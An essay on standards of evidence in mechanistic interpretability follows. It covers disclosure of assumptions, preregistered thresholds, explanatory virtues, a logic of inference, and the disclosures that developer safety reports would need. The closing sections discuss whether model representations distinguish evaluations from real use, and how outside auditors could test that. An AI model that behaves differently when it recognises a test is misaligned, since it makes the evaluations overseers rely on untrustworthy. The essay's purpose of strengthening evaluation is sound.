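Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to assumptions, though six discussed their assumptions in part. Five treated a good score, for example on faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Of these papers, 19 or 26 used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

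The audit is weaker than these figures suggest. The coders of the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where a numbered section from the main text would not normally appear. They agreed on how fully authors had disclosed their assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification failed the hardest version of their completeness test, yet the single coder in the smaller audit recorded that the study contained no test that could have refuted its claims. The audit is good evidence that authors seldom collect their assumptions in one place, but not that they seldom test them.

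The rule would still be worth having, because it would add perhaps a page to a paper. Stander and colleagues would have had to say how their interventions should turn out if the coset account were false, a question Wu and colleagues later answered. But authors might copy standard wording from one paper to the next, as Lin and Liu admit. An author could also avoid the rule by replacing "causes" with "is associated with" and leaving readers to draw the stronger conclusion.

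### Setting the bar in advance

Disclosure doesn't stop researchers from deciding afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. To prevent this, McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. An explanation had to closely reproduce the model's outputs and weights, and its predictions about patching and ablation had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.

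In practice, three of the four tests could not fail. McCann had planned to compare the network with a program written by hand, but instead built the "explanation" out of the trained network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. His original method for predicting the effect of a patch did badly, with a negative correlation in three of five networks, so he replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurement. Only the comparison of outputs could have failed, and its error was 1.74 times the limit.

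McCann reports all of this openly, including where the plan changed. The thresholds were also useful when he applied the explanation of one network to others trained from different starting points. The correlations were only 0.52–0.69, so he investigated and concluded that the networks store similar features in rotated coordinates. But the study shows that a threshold does little by itself. Researchers also need to state in advance how an incorrect explanation would score, and to keep the method of measurement fixed along with the threshold.

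### Conditions and virtues

We can use a fixed threshold to judge whether an explanation is good enough, but not to choose between two explanations that pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with conditions that any valid explanation has to meet. It must be about the network rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace the steps from cause to effect, and make predictions that could turn out false.

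They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that the network contains one correct explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. The results of Méloux and colleagues make this harder to accept, unless stricter matching would eliminate most of the explanations they found.

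Both accounts of group multiplication aim to meet all four conditions, so the conditions can't choose between them. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) turn to what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, features of a theory that make it more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity and success with data that nobody had when they formed the theory. One of the less familiar virtues is co-explanation, which for two observations x₁ and x₂ is

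log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E))].

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation E accounts for the observations together than separately. Suppose x₁ is the observation that a unit is constant on cosets, x₂ is the observation that it uses a single representation, and each has a probability of one half under E. If they are independent under E, their joint probability is one quarter, and the co-explanation is log 1 = 0. If E implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is one half, and the co-explanation is log 2. The account with the corners gains co-explanation in this way because any unit that fits it has both properties.

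Another virtue of an explanation E is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to E would improve its accuracy minus its complexity, log P(data | E) − k(E). The coset account does poorly here, since we can change the numbers in its units almost freely without contradicting the account.

These virtues describe well why the third account is better, but they are hard to apply. Nobody knows how probable a finding would be under most explanations of a language model. An explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in, and an account in terms of representations is short only for readers who already know group theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. They consider the proof method used by Wu and colleagues especially promising, but Jaburi co-wrote that study, so the endorsement is not independent.

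### From finding a part to explaining it

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the experiments and ask what each kind of result allows a researcher to conclude and which question it leaves for the next experiment. In their view, a researcher should treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. She should then establish whether the network uses the information she has found, what the component does, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. At every stage she should ask how much the answer depends on the method of measurement.

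Their best examples come from neuroscience. A zebra finch's song breaks down at once if researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recovers if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions, so the first experiment showed that the silenced region could affect singing but not what it normally contributes. In mice preparing to move, silencing one side of a motor area disturbed its activity only briefly, but silencing both sides prevented recovery while the mice waited to move. Each side could apparently restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

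The dispute over group multiplication went wrong at the same point. Ablations had shown that certain units mattered, and both teams then made claims about what those units did together. Hu and colleagues' questions would have exposed the gap, but Hu and colleagues don't say what counts as a sufficient answer, and answering every question would take several times as many experiments. They expect most studies to address only some of the questions. That is realistic, but researchers who do so shouldn't claim to have found the mechanism.

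### Is it enough that an explanation works?

Some researchers would rather ask whether an explanation is useful than whether it is true. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as a way to accept several explanations at once, since we may not need to know which is true if each predicts what a network will do and lets us control it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as one form of success with new data, and note that researchers already test sparse autoencoders on tasks such as removing unwanted knowledge from a model.

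Usefulness has a clear advantage over most of the other rules because it is hard to fake. If an explanation helps an engineer find a fault in the training data, others can check that it did so without settling any philosophical question. The proofs of Wu and colleagues test usefulness in practice by measuring how much work an explanation saves.

But an explanation's usefulness for a task is good evidence for it over a rival only if the two have different implications for that task. An engineer could have used either the matrix or the coset account to decide which units to keep. Similarly, "suspects a test" and "recognises test formatting" might work equally well for flagging unrealistic evaluations. They have very different implications for a deployed model that receives a carefully disguised test, since a developer who believed the second could hope to fool the model by changing the format.

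### What safety reports would have to add

Readers of a developer's safety report usually can't rerun its experiments, so they depend on what it discloses. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5's representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. That sentence alone doesn't give an error rate for "largely" or specify whether the representations track the model's situation or only the style of the prompt.

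The study of natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a better example of disclosure. It drew on an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. The study gives the rate at which the measure flagged ordinary conversations, compares the automated grader with human graders, and describes cases where the generated text was wrong or omitted a suspicion that the model had stated. Outsiders still can't check the central results on Opus 4.6 without its activations.

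A developer could also let outsiders test its claims without releasing the model. For each claim about an internal state, it could report the most plausible rival explanation and the result, specified before the experiment, that would favour that rival. Outside auditors could then write prompts to distinguish the two explanations, and the developer could run them and publish every score. For Sonnet 5, the auditors might write real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like real requests. If the representations tracked how a prompt looked rather than whether it was a test, the developer would have to withdraw the claim that they distinguish evaluations from real use.
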